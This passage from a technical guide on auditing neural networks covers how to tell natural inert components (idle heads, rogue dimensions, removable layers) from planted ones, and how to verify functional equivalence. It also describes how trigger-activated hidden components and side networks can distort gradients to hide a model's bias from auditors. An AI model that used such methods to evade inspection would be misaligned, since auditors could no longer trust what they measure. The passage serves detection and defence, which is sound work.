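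The difference was largest in the four OLMo-2 models. At most 2.14% of their heads were removable when selected by first-token attention, compared with 8.34% to 20.60% when selected by output length relative to the layer average. The output-length cutoff also varied less across tasks. To mark 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model as idle, the researchers needed a first-token attention cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The output-length cutoff stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 of the layer average on all three benchmarks they tried.

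Whether a head is idle also depends on the text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in Llama-2-7B that is idle on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code. Setting its output to zero hurts the model's performance only on code. An examiner who tested the head only on Wikipedia would call it inert, and would make the same mistake with a planted component that activates only on a trigger.

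Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on strings of characters in which three characters were triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeated the one before the trigger, and everywhere else it followed fixed probabilities. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token elsewhere, while the ordinary units learned the fixed probabilities. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend to something. Attending to the start token adds almost nothing to the head's output, because that token's value vector shrinks almost to zero during training. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows all the weights to be zero, the pattern disappeared in this small model.

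Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of head scores in the 14-model study, which helps an examiner who needs a reference model. The removable share was less stable. It was 8.34% in the OLMo-2 base model and between 18.95% and 20.60% in its three fine-tuned versions, while in Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 17.11% to 10.97% after fine-tuning. A removable share that doubles after fine-tuning is therefore not a sign of tampering.

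### Rogue dimensions

An idle head mainly misleads people who read attention patterns, while a few dimensions of the residual stream can mislead anyone who compares activations. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Because the numerator is a sum, we can calculate how much each dimension contributes to the similarity.

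In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each model had 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.0% and 99.6% of the average. They called such dimensions "rogue". In two older sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, no dimension contributed more than 10.5%.

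A dimension can account for a large share of the average similarity without mattering much. If its value is huge and the same for every token, it pushes all similarities towards 1 but may leave their order nearly intact. The order changes when the huge values vary between tokens. Take three tokens with the activations A = (10, 1), B = (−10, 1) and C = (10, −1). The cosine of A and C is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98, and that of A and B is −0.98. Without the first dimension, the cosine of A and C is −1 and that of A and B is 1.

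To find out which case applied, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the similarities of the same pairs without the top dimension and calculated r-squared, the share of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones account for. It was 0.998 for word2vec, but 0.028 in XLNet's layer 12 and 0.046 in BERT's layer 11. In those two layers, the original similarities reflected almost nothing of the other 767 dimensions.

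They also measured how much each dimension affects the outputs by setting it to zero and computing the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected the predictions more than an average dimension did, so they were not inert, but their influence on measured similarity was far out of proportion to their influence on the outputs.

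They recommend standardising the activations. For each dimension, the examiner computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over a large sample of tokens and replaces every activation x with (x − μ)/σ. Every dimension then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so none can dominate through size. On four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, standardised activations agreed better with the ratings in nearly all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied widely.

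Standardisation corrects for the size of dimensions but not for their number. In the toy network with the cancelling pair, the two extra units supply 99.995% of the inner product between two inputs. After standardisation, all three units have identical values, but the pair still supplies two thirds of the inner product.

### Rogue dimensions in newer models

Larger and more recent models have such dimensions too. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) counted the dimensions whose typical size exceeds 15 times the median in at least one layer. They found 10 of 768 in GPT-2, 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. Across the five models they counted, these dimensions made up 0.3% to 1.3% of the total. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*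 (2025) reports the same phenomenon in the speech model wav2vec2.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the share of total variance that sits in a single dimension in 19 models. The share was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3% in Mistral-7B, and at most 0.5% in nine of the ten models trained specifically to compare texts. In the nine most affected models, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels from 0.324 to 0.417. It also eliminated 87% of the advantage that other similarity measures had over cosine, compared with 10% for removing ten random directions. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information. An examiner should therefore check whether a model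 needs this correction before applying it.

Other recent evidence suggests that extreme dimensions can matter for the outputs. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies last-layer dimensions that are extreme on most inputs. Massive activations, by contrast, occur at only a few tokens. The researchers gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and tested whether the models predicted the next token correctly. The table gives the results for four of the models.

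| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, outliers set to zero | Distinct tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 and 11,233 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 and 11,116 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 and 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 and 9,026 |

Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push the output towards very common words such as "the", and the remaining dimensions outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

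OPT-13B and Gemma-9B look like exceptions because their outlier dimensions are inert when judged by accuracy alone. However, OPT-13B predicted 14% more distinct tokens without these dimensions, while removing random dimensions left that number the same to three digits. Its predictions had therefore changed on many inputs, with gains and losses in accuracy nearly balancing. Macocco and colleagues also found that the four dimensions' contributions to their favoured token's logit sum to almost zero, possibly because they cancel. If so, ordinary training produced something close to the toy network's cancelling pair.

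### Removable layers

Engineers sometimes delete whole layers to make models faster, and their experiments show that whether a layer seems inert depends heavily on the task used to test it. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some early layers in Qwen2.5-7B or some deep ones in Llama-3.1-8B made hardly any difference. Removing certain other layers made the models much worse at mathematics and programming, though they still wrote summaries about as well as before. Without certain middle layers, Llama often failed to produce even the first token of the answer to questions like "What is (7 + 5) − 6?".

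Removing a quarter of the layers made the contrast greater. After retraining, Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice and similar tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining on similar problems raised it only to 51.5%. The 12% of heads counted as inactive were tested on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, so some of them may matter when a model has to work out a long answer.

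The choice of test data affects which layers look redundant. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the seven layers of Qwen3 8B whose individual removal did the least damage. When they measured damage by perplexity on web text, removing the layers raised the model's average perplexity on three text collections from 15.6 to 25.4. When they measured it on commonsense questions, they selected different layers, and average perplexity rose to 7,165. They conclude that redundancy depends on the data and the objective and is not a fixed property of a model.

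How much of a model appears inert can depend on which token's prediction is measured. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changes the prediction at the current token but has little effect on predictions at later tokens.

A popular way to identify inert layers without ablation is to pick those whose output has a high cosine similarity with their input. According to *SimDiff* (2026), removing layers chosen this way can make some models collapse. Rogue dimensions are one possible reason. If a layer receives (100, 1, 0) and outputs (100, 0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.9999, even though the layer has changed every value except the first. A high similarity score therefore doesn't establish that a layer is inert.

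Repairing a model after removing layers also makes it harder to tell whether those layers were inert. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families, with and without a linear map in place of the missing layers. The best layers to remove were scattered without the map but formed one continuous block with it. A layer that a linear map can replace does something simple, but it is not inert if the model fails without the map. If a developer reports removing a layer without harm, an examiner should ask whether they repaired the model afterwards.

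### Building a baseline

Without a baseline, an untouched model can look badly tampered with. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarities to compare how 12 models represent emotions. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated with each of the other eleven at only 0.17 to 0.25. The paper attributes these low correlations to a few directions that dominate the cosine similarities and leave mostly noise, not to an unusual representation of emotions.

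An examiner can build a baseline as follows.

1. Collect reference models with the same design and a similar size, including the base model and other fine-tuned versions of it if they are available. Size matters because, in the study of inactive heads, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model differed from its smaller relatives on most scores.
2. Fix the inputs and the other settings of the ablation test before looking at the suspect model, and use them for every model. The inputs should include code, mathematics and long answers as well as ordinary prose.
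3. Run the test on every component of the reference models and the suspect model, and on any groups of components that are of interest.
4. Plot output change on one axis and diagnostic change on the other, with a separate plot for each kind of component and, if there are enough points, for each range of depth. The points from the reference models form a cloud.
5. Flag any component of the suspect model that lies outside the cloud, above all one whose diagnostic change is far larger than that of reference components with a similar output change.
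6. Repeat the measurement for flagged components on new inputs and with another replacement value.

On a plot of output change against diagnostic change, XLNet's rogue dimension would show almost no output change and an enormous diagnostic change, as a planted component would. If other XLNet-like models had a point in the same area, the examiner would have no reason to flag XLNet's rogue dimension.

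The boundary of the cloud has to allow for the number of components. If the examiner draws it so that 99.9% of reference heads fall inside, an ordinary model with 1,024 heads will have about one head outside by chance. If the heads varied independently, 64% of such models would have at least one. A better method is to compute one figure per model, such as the distance of its most extreme head from the cloud, and compare that figure across models. The strength of the evidence is then limited by the number of reference models. With ten of them, an ordinary eleventh model of the same kind has a 1 in 11 chance of being the most extreme, so ranking first is only weak evidence that a model is abnormal.

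Even a good test raises mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose examiners inspect 1,010 models, all of which have some natural inert components and 10 of which also contain a planted one. If the baseline test flags 90% of the tampered models and 5% of the ordinary ones, it flags 9 tampered models and 50 ordinary ones.

| Grounds for raising an alarm | Tampered models flagged | Ordinary models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
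|---|---|---|---|
| The model has an inert component | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The model fails the baseline test | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The model fails two such tests with independent errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |

The last row depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors. A natural rogue dimension can trigger both a cosine similarity test and a variance test for the same reason. If the same 50 ordinary models fail both tests, the second test removes no false alarms, and only 14% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second test should therefore measure something that the suspected natural cause does not affect.

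## Checking that the model computes the same function without the component

An ablation result covers only the inputs the examiner tested. To support the wider claim that a component does nothing, the examiner must compare the original model with a copy without it. Running both on random inputs works for a model of any size, but it only gives an upper bound on how often their outputs differ. Certain patterns in the weights guarantee equal outputs on every input. Without such a pattern, verification software can sometimes prove that the outputs agree throughout a region of inputs, though so far only for fairly small networks.

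### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the two models disagree on a share p of the inputs that occur in use. The chance that they agree on all of n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n, this is close to e⁻³, or about 5%. If the models agree on all n inputs, the examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 inputs. If they disagree on exactly one input, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

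At a rate of 0.03%, removing the component could still change 300,000 answers a day in a model that handles a billion requests a day. Users of that model would also set off a behaviour triggered by one input in a billion about once a day. A test of 10,000 random inputs is nearly worthless for detecting such a behaviour, because it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger. Raising that chance to 95% would require about three billion inputs, which would take nearly a year at 100 inputs a second.

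Guessing the kind of text that contains the trigger can greatly reduce the sample size needed. If the trigger appears in one legal contract in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 contracts has a 95% chance of including it. The resulting bound applies only to contracts.

Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the examiner should count texts instead of tokens when calculating the bound. Even a 0.03% chance of a different token at each step would make about 26% of 1,000-token replies differ somewhere. Testing many components also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. For the bounds on 1,024 heads to hold all at once with 95% confidence, each has to be about 10/n instead of 3/n.

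### Measuring the difference between two outputs

Whether two outputs count as equal depends on the measure. The table shows four hypothetical removals in a model with two possible answers, A and B, whose logits appear in that order.

| Effect of the removal | Logits before | Logits after | Same top answer | KL divergence | Largest logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker preference for A | 2, 1 | 1.1, 1 | yes | 0.089 | 0.9 |
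| Near tie tips over | 1.01, 1 | 0.99, 1 | no | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Rare answer becomes less rare | 0, −13.8 | 0, −6.9 | yes | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Both logits shift together | 2, 1 | 102, 101 | yes | 0 | 100 |

Comparing top answers misses the weaker preference and exaggerates the change in the near tie. It also misses the change in the rare answer, B, whose probability rises from about one in a million to one in a thousand. Language models often draw each token at random according to its probability, so B would then appear about a thousand times as often. The KL divergence stays small despite this change because it weights each answer by its original probability.

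A limit on the logit difference is the strictest of the three. If no logit moves by more than δ, the exponential of each logit changes by a factor of at most e^δ, and so does the sum that softmax divides by. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2δ), and the KL divergence is at most 2δ. The top answer stays the same wherever its logit led the next highest by more than 2δ. For δ = 0.01, every probability stays within about 2% of its original value.

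The reverse is not true, as the shared shift in the table shows. An examiner who cares only about probabilities can subtract the average shift before looking for the largest difference.

*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) gives an example of a unit whose removal never changes the label but, on one input, moves the two scores from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, narrowing the gap between them from 1.0 to 0.4. Conversely, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that two classifiers can give nearly the same scores as each other throughout a region and still choose different labels somewhere in it.

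Rounding sets a lower limit on what counts as a difference. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 256 and 512 in steps of 2. If the toy network rounded to this format after each addition, then at x = 1.1 it would add 2.2 and 330, round 332.2 to 332, subtract 330 and output 2 instead of 2.2. A pair that cancels in exact arithmetic would change the output by 9%. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a testing tool that compares intermediate values with those of a trusted reference and uses a tolerance analysis to separate real faults from numerical error. An examiner can get a rough tolerance by running the unmodified model under different hardware settings and recording the largest difference between outputs.

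### Which inputs to run

The 3/n bound requires a random sample of ordinary inputs, so the examiner should keep hand-picked inputs in a separate set. That set can include rare languages, damaged text, random tokens and other off-data inputs, such as the untaxed applicant in the loan example.

If removing the component changes the model's outputs on strange inputs, this proves that the component is not inert on those inputs, but it does not suggest tampering. Teuber and colleagues point out that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so it is typically impossible to prove that the original and pruned networks give the same labels over large parts of the input space. The examiner can judge the size of the change by including the same strange inputs in the baseline from reference models.

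One can also search for disagreements by using gradients to adjust an input until the two models' outputs diverge. In one of Teuber and colleagues' comparisons on digit classifiers, the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN found 110 inputs that disproved equivalence, while their own tool found 62. They suspect that α,β-CROWN did better because it includes such attack techniques. A successful search shows that the models disagree on that input, but a failed search gives no bound on the disagreement rate, because the inputs it tried were not a random sample.

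### Patterns in the weights that guarantee equality

No finite sample can exclude a rare disagreement, but the weights sometimes can. The theory is most complete for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With a single input x, such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ),

where each unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a, and d is the output bias. As Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, explains, Sussmann showed in 1992 that a network of this kind with fewer units can compute the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

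- A unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing.
- A unit has an incoming weight of zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and bias. A single unit can replace them, with the sum of their outgoing weights.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and bias except that both signs are reversed. A single unit can replace them, with the difference of their outgoing weights.

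The theorem holds in both directions, so it can also refute a claim that a component is inert. If a network meets none of the conditions, removing any unit or group of units changes the output on some input.

Farrugia-Roberts turns the conditions into an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network:

1. Delete every unit whose incoming weight is zero and add its constant to the output bias.
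2. Reverse signs where necessary so that all incoming weights are positive. Sort the units so that duplicates stand next to each other, and merge each group of duplicates into one unit.
3. Delete every merged unit whose total outgoing weight is zero.

The toy network uses ReLU instead of tanh, but merging exact duplicates works for any activation function. Its two extra units have the same incoming weight, 100, and the same bias, 0, so they can be merged into one unit. Their outgoing weights of 3 and −3 add up to 0, so the merged unit contributes nothing and can be removed, leaving only the unit with outgoing weight 2. This shows, without running any inputs, that the network's output is the same for every x without the two extra units.

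In a tanh network, two units with outgoing weights of 3 and 3 also cancel if their incoming weights are 100 and −100 and their biases are zero. A search only for opposite outgoing weights would miss this pair.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* adds a fixed order for the units that remain after reduction. Two networks of this type compute the same function exactly when their reduced, ordered versions have identical parameters. An examiner can therefore compare a suspect network with a reference network even if someone has shuffled the units or added superfluous ones.

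### Why near matches are hard

Trained weights rarely match exactly, so an examiner also has to look for units that nearly match. Farrugia-Roberts asks how few units a network would need if each weight could change by up to ε. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every network.

The problem is hard partly because units can be grouped in many ways. Suppose three units have incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, equal biases, and an ε of 0.1. A simple method that starts a group at 1.0 puts 1.1 in it but needs a second group for 1.2. Starting at 1.1 puts all three in one group. With thousands of units that differ in both weight and bias, the number of possible groupings becomes enormous. Farrugia-Roberts proves the problem's hardness by encoding logic puzzles as arrangements of such units. Cancellation adds to the difficulty, because the best grouping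 may be one in which the outgoing weights nearly add up to zero. Finding it resembles the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

These proofs concern the worst case. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is equally hard in theory but often easy in practice. The simple grouping method never underestimates the number of units needed, so any small network it finds nearby does exist, but it can miss one. A developer could create a hard case deliberately, and there are proofs that some hidden behaviour cannot be found efficiently.

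Similar weights don't guarantee similar outputs either, as the toy network's sensitivity to weight noise showed. The examiner should therefore treat near matches as candidates and measure how much the outputs change after removing them.

### ReLU units, deeper networks and transformers

ReLU units have redundancies that tanh units lack. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves its contribution unchanged, so duplicates can have very different weights. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes this ambiguity by scaling each unit's weights to a standard length. In the toy network, all three units then have an incoming weight of 1, and their outgoing weights are 2, 300 and −300. Merging them leaves one unit with weight 2. This proves that one unit is enough, but we can no longer tell which of the three was the real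 one. Kutomanov also uses a sample of inputs to list units that are dead, always active or identical. These units are only candidates, because an input outside the sample may activate a unit that looks dead.

Tanh and ReLU also differ when the sign of a unit's input is reversed. For tanh, a unit and its mirror image sum to zero. For ReLU, the difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, a linear term that other units may cancel. Comparing units two at a time would miss that cancellation, but a complete check exists for a single hidden layer. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, a group of units adds a set of kinks, one wherever some z crosses zero, plus a linear remainder. Kinks in different places cannot cancel. The group is therefore idle on every input exactly when the scaled outgoing weights at each kink sum to zero and the linear remainder is zero. The toy network's pair passes this check because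 the weights at its only kink sum to 300 − 300 = 0 and the remainder is 300x/2 − 300x/2 = 0.

With more layers, a unit can affect the layers just after it and still leave the output unchanged. Lahav and Katz call this forward redundancy. In their small example, an input of 1 gives a unit the value 1 and the network the output 12. Setting the unit to zero changes the next two layers but not the output, and the output also stays the same for every other input. Farrugia-Roberts notes that nobody has catalogued all the redundancies that such interactions between layers can create. For tanh networks with several layers, Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993) proves that two networks with the same output are the same up to symmetry if their weights avoid certain coincidences, such as zeros and simple ratios. Such a network can therefore contain an inert unit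 only if its weights have one of these coincidences.

In a transformer, the examiner can apply the checks for zero, constant and duplicate units to each block of ordinary units. Sorting weights takes little compute, so this works even for the largest models. If the blocks have no output bias, as in many language models, the examiner has to add one to absorb a constant unit's contribution. Two attention heads can also cancel if they attend to the same tokens with the same weights but write opposite vectors. To find such pairs, the examiner has to compare products of the heads' matrices, because different matrices can have the same product. These checks find exact redundancy within a layer but miss components that cancel only in later layers or only on ordinary inputs.

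### Proving equality over a region of inputs

Verification software can prove equality even when the weights match none of these patterns. It takes the original network, the reduced network, a region of inputs and a tolerance ε, and searches for an input in the region on which the outputs differ by more than ε. If it proves that none exists, the networks are ε-equivalent in that region.

A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so in principle the software could check every on-off combination separately. But 300 undecided units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check, so verifiers start with approximate bounds.

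In the toy network with x between −1 and 1, each extra unit receives 100x, which lies between −100 and 100, so it may be on or off. A common approximation replaces ReLU(z) with a band that is certain to contain it, in this case z/2 plus an unknown amount between 0 and 50. For the pair, the z/2 terms cancel, leaving three times one unknown amount minus three times the other. Because the approximation treats the two amounts as unrelated, the result could be anything from −150 to 150. The verifier therefore cannot rule out a difference of 150 between the networks, although the true difference is zero. Running the suspicious input through both networks shows that this is a false alarm.

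Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. For x above 0, both extra units are on and the pair contributes 300x − 300x = 0. For x below 0, both are off and the pair again contributes 0. Together, the two cases prove equality over the whole range. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The software computes bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and repeats this until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample. The number of parts can grow very quickly, so much of the research concerns which unit to split next.

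Tracking the difference between the two networks directly also helps. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, VeryDiff, that bounds this difference layer by layer. A unit with the same weights and the same input in both networks adds exactly zero to the difference, even if the tool cannot determine whether the unit is on. On one set of pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN.

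Tracking the difference does not help to prove that the top answers always agree, so Teuber and colleagues proposed requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. If the original gives an answer a probability of at least 90%, that answer's logit exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so it remains the top answer if each logit changes by less than 1.1. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. In some of the cases that both tools could prove, the guarantee covered only inputs on which the original was at least 99.99999% confident.

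Exact verification is hard in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same top answer is coNP-complete, so no algorithm is fast in every case unless P equals NP. Deciding ε-equivalence is equally hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that slightly randomising the weights does not remove this difficulty.

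### What the proofs have covered

Lahav and Katz used verification to check whether a given unit can be removed. They tested 45 networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 310 units, including five inputs. Their software computed bounds for every unit, ran 100,000 random inputs to rule out candidates, and then tried to prove each remaining candidate redundant, with a limit of four hours per proof.

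Over the full range of inputs, about 4% of the neurons were always off. The researchers divided the range of each input into eight parts, which gave 32,768 small regions. In a sample of 50 of these regions, they could remove an average of 82.5% of the neurons. So a neuron can be essential to the network as a whole and still be provably removable in almost any small region.

However, "removable" is broader here than "inert". The 82.5% includes 12.3 points for neurons whose removal preserved the label but could change the scores. The other 70.2 points are for neurons that never switched, and about a fifth of those were always on. An always-on ReLU unit passes on its input, so software can fold it into the next layer, but deleting it without that adjustment would change the output. Only about 55% of the neurons were provably always off. The researchers' method for removing many label-preserving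 neurons at once also failed in a quarter of the regions.

Allowing small errors doesn't make the proofs much more useful. When Lahav and Katz allowed an error of up to 0.0001 at each removed unit, they could guarantee that the output changed by at most 0.02. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 per unit weakened the guarantee to 525.1 and increased the share of neurons removed by less than one percentage point. They describe these bounds as far from tight, so the real changes may be much smaller.

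A compromise is to prove that two networks agree on most of a region instead of all of it. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) bounds the difference between a network and its compressed version with linear functions of the input, then calculates how often those functions can exceed the tolerance. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the method could guarantee agreement on 99.99% of a region in which each pixel varied by up to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fourth layer, the permitted variation fell to 0.017. The 99.99% refers to points spread evenly over the region, most of which look like an image with added noise, so it doesn't measure how often the networks agree on images in use.

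An examiner with many candidate components may be able to reuse parts of earlier proofs. *MUC-G4* (2025) does this for compressed networks. Reuse worked better after quantisation, which rounds the weights, than after pruning, which can change which units are active and make the search require more computation.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition allowed up to six hours for each set of problems. One set used VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, so the number of weights is not the only limit. A problem this large is manageable only if the inputs vary so little that most units are certain to stay on or off. For larger networks and input regions, NNV, one of the competing tools, offers a method with only probabilistic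 guarantees.

Proofs about a whole language model are not yet feasible. LLaMA-2-7B has about 350,000 ordinary hidden units, each computing a separate value for every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and they do not form a small region around one example. Attention also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the network is not piecewise linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) bounds these products by taking the smaller of two upper bounds, a and b. The smaller bound equals a − ReLU(a − b), so software designed for ReLU can handle it. This makes the bounds tighter but does not reduce the number of possible prompts.

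Equivalence proofs exist for large models, but they don't show whether a model computes the same function without one of its components. The tools that *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* discusses check whether two programs carry out the same model's calculations, for example on one machine and on many. They can match operations by algebraic rules because both programs implement the whole model.

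Some local proofs are still possible in a language model. Many transformers normalise the vector that enters each block, which limits its length to √d for d dimensions, apart from a learned scaling that the examiner can fold into the weights. The input to a ReLU unit with incoming weights of length w and bias c is then at most w·√d + c. If d is 4,096 and w is 0.5, the limit is 32 + c, so a unit with a bias below −32 outputs zero for every possible text. The proof is short, but it requires a ReLU and a strongly negative bias, and many current language models have neither.

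Once an examiner has proved that a component is inert, they can remove it and compute the diagnostics on the smaller network, which gives the same outputs on all the inputs the proof covers. The proof does not show how the component became inert. The aircraft networks acquired their dead units through ordinary training, but a deliberately disabled unit would pass the same test. To tell the two apart, an examiner needs other evidence, such as versions of the model saved during training.

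## Testing whether gradients reflect what the model uses

Attribution by input gradient takes little compute, because a single backward pass (a computation from the output back to the input) scores every word or pixel. A component can distort these scores without changing the predictions on ordinary inputs if it affects the output only on unusual inputs, or if its effect on the output is tiny but varies quickly as the input changes. To detect this, an examiner can change the input and measure how the output changes, average gradients over many inputs, or keep only the part of the gradient that describes realistic changes to the input.

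### A classifier whose gradients pointed to the wrong words

In their 2020 experiment, Wang and colleagues ran a side network with nearly uniform outputs and large gradients beside a classifier that labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the side network left 99% of the classifier's predictions unchanged, and accuracy was 92.7% without it and 92.8% with it. The researchers recorded how often three attribution methods ranked the first word of a sentence as the most important.

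| Attribution method | Original classifier | With side network | With side network and altered classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual input. The side network hardly affected Integrated Gradients until the researchers altered the real classifier as well. On another task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same alteration raised the figure for Integrated Gradients only to 5.6%.

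Distorted gradients can hide a bias from an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a biography whether its subject was a surgeon or a physician. They kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians in the data, which encouraged the model to rely on gender. In the original classifier, pronouns such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15% above the average word's. With the side network, their scores were 56% below average. The pronouns' SmoothGrad scores fell from 17% above average to 51% below. Integrated Gradients still revealed the bias, with pronoun scores 43% above average without the side network and 54% above with it.

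Wang and colleagues thought the side network would be hard to detect by inspecting the weights alone, although such a network can leave traces there. They suggested fine-tuning the model, or training a new one to imitate it, to try to remove the distortion. But retraining also changes the underlying model, so a change in the gradients afterwards would not prove tampering. An examiner who has a reference model can retrain it in the same way and see how much its gradients change. Wang and colleagues mainly advised using several analysis methods, as varied as possible, but left open whether a single model could mislead all of them.

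A component that barely changes a model's output can still have a large effect on its gradient. Consider a model with one input that computes 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. At x = 1 the model's gradient is 7.6, and 5.6 of this comes from the sine term. A component can't alter the input gradient if the outputs with and without it are exactly equal on every input, but it can if they only agree to within 0.01.

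### What the data leave open

A model's gradients can be misleading because its outputs on real data only partly determine them. Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the model's outputs on the data determine its slope only in the directions along which the data vary. Anders and colleagues proved that for any smooth model, and almost any choice of slopes in the other directions, another model has those slopes and exactly the same outputs on the data.

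In the loan model, adding 1000·(0, 0.4, −1) to the weights on gender, income and taxes changes no real applicant's score, but it changes the gradient from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender's share of the gradient's total absolute value falls from 90% (0.9/1) to 0.06% (0.9/1401).

Images have far more directions in which the data do not vary. Anders and colleagues show that if the data vary in d directions and each input has D numbers, the gradient can match an arbitrary pattern with a mean squared error of at most d/D, on a scale where scores run from −0.5 to 0.5. Each FashionMNIST clothing picture has 784 pixels, and the researchers used 30 directions to describe the variation around it, so the bound is about 0.04. They altered classifiers so that the attribution maps resembled the number 42. Accuracy on FashionMNIST fell from 94.72% to between 94.48% and 94.68%.

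The ripple and the loan model fail differently, so a test can catch one and miss the other. The ripple's gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. The loan model's gradient is accurate over any distance, but its entries describe changes that never occur.

### Comparing the gradient with measured effects

The most direct test is to predict from the gradient how the output will respond to a change, and then make the change.

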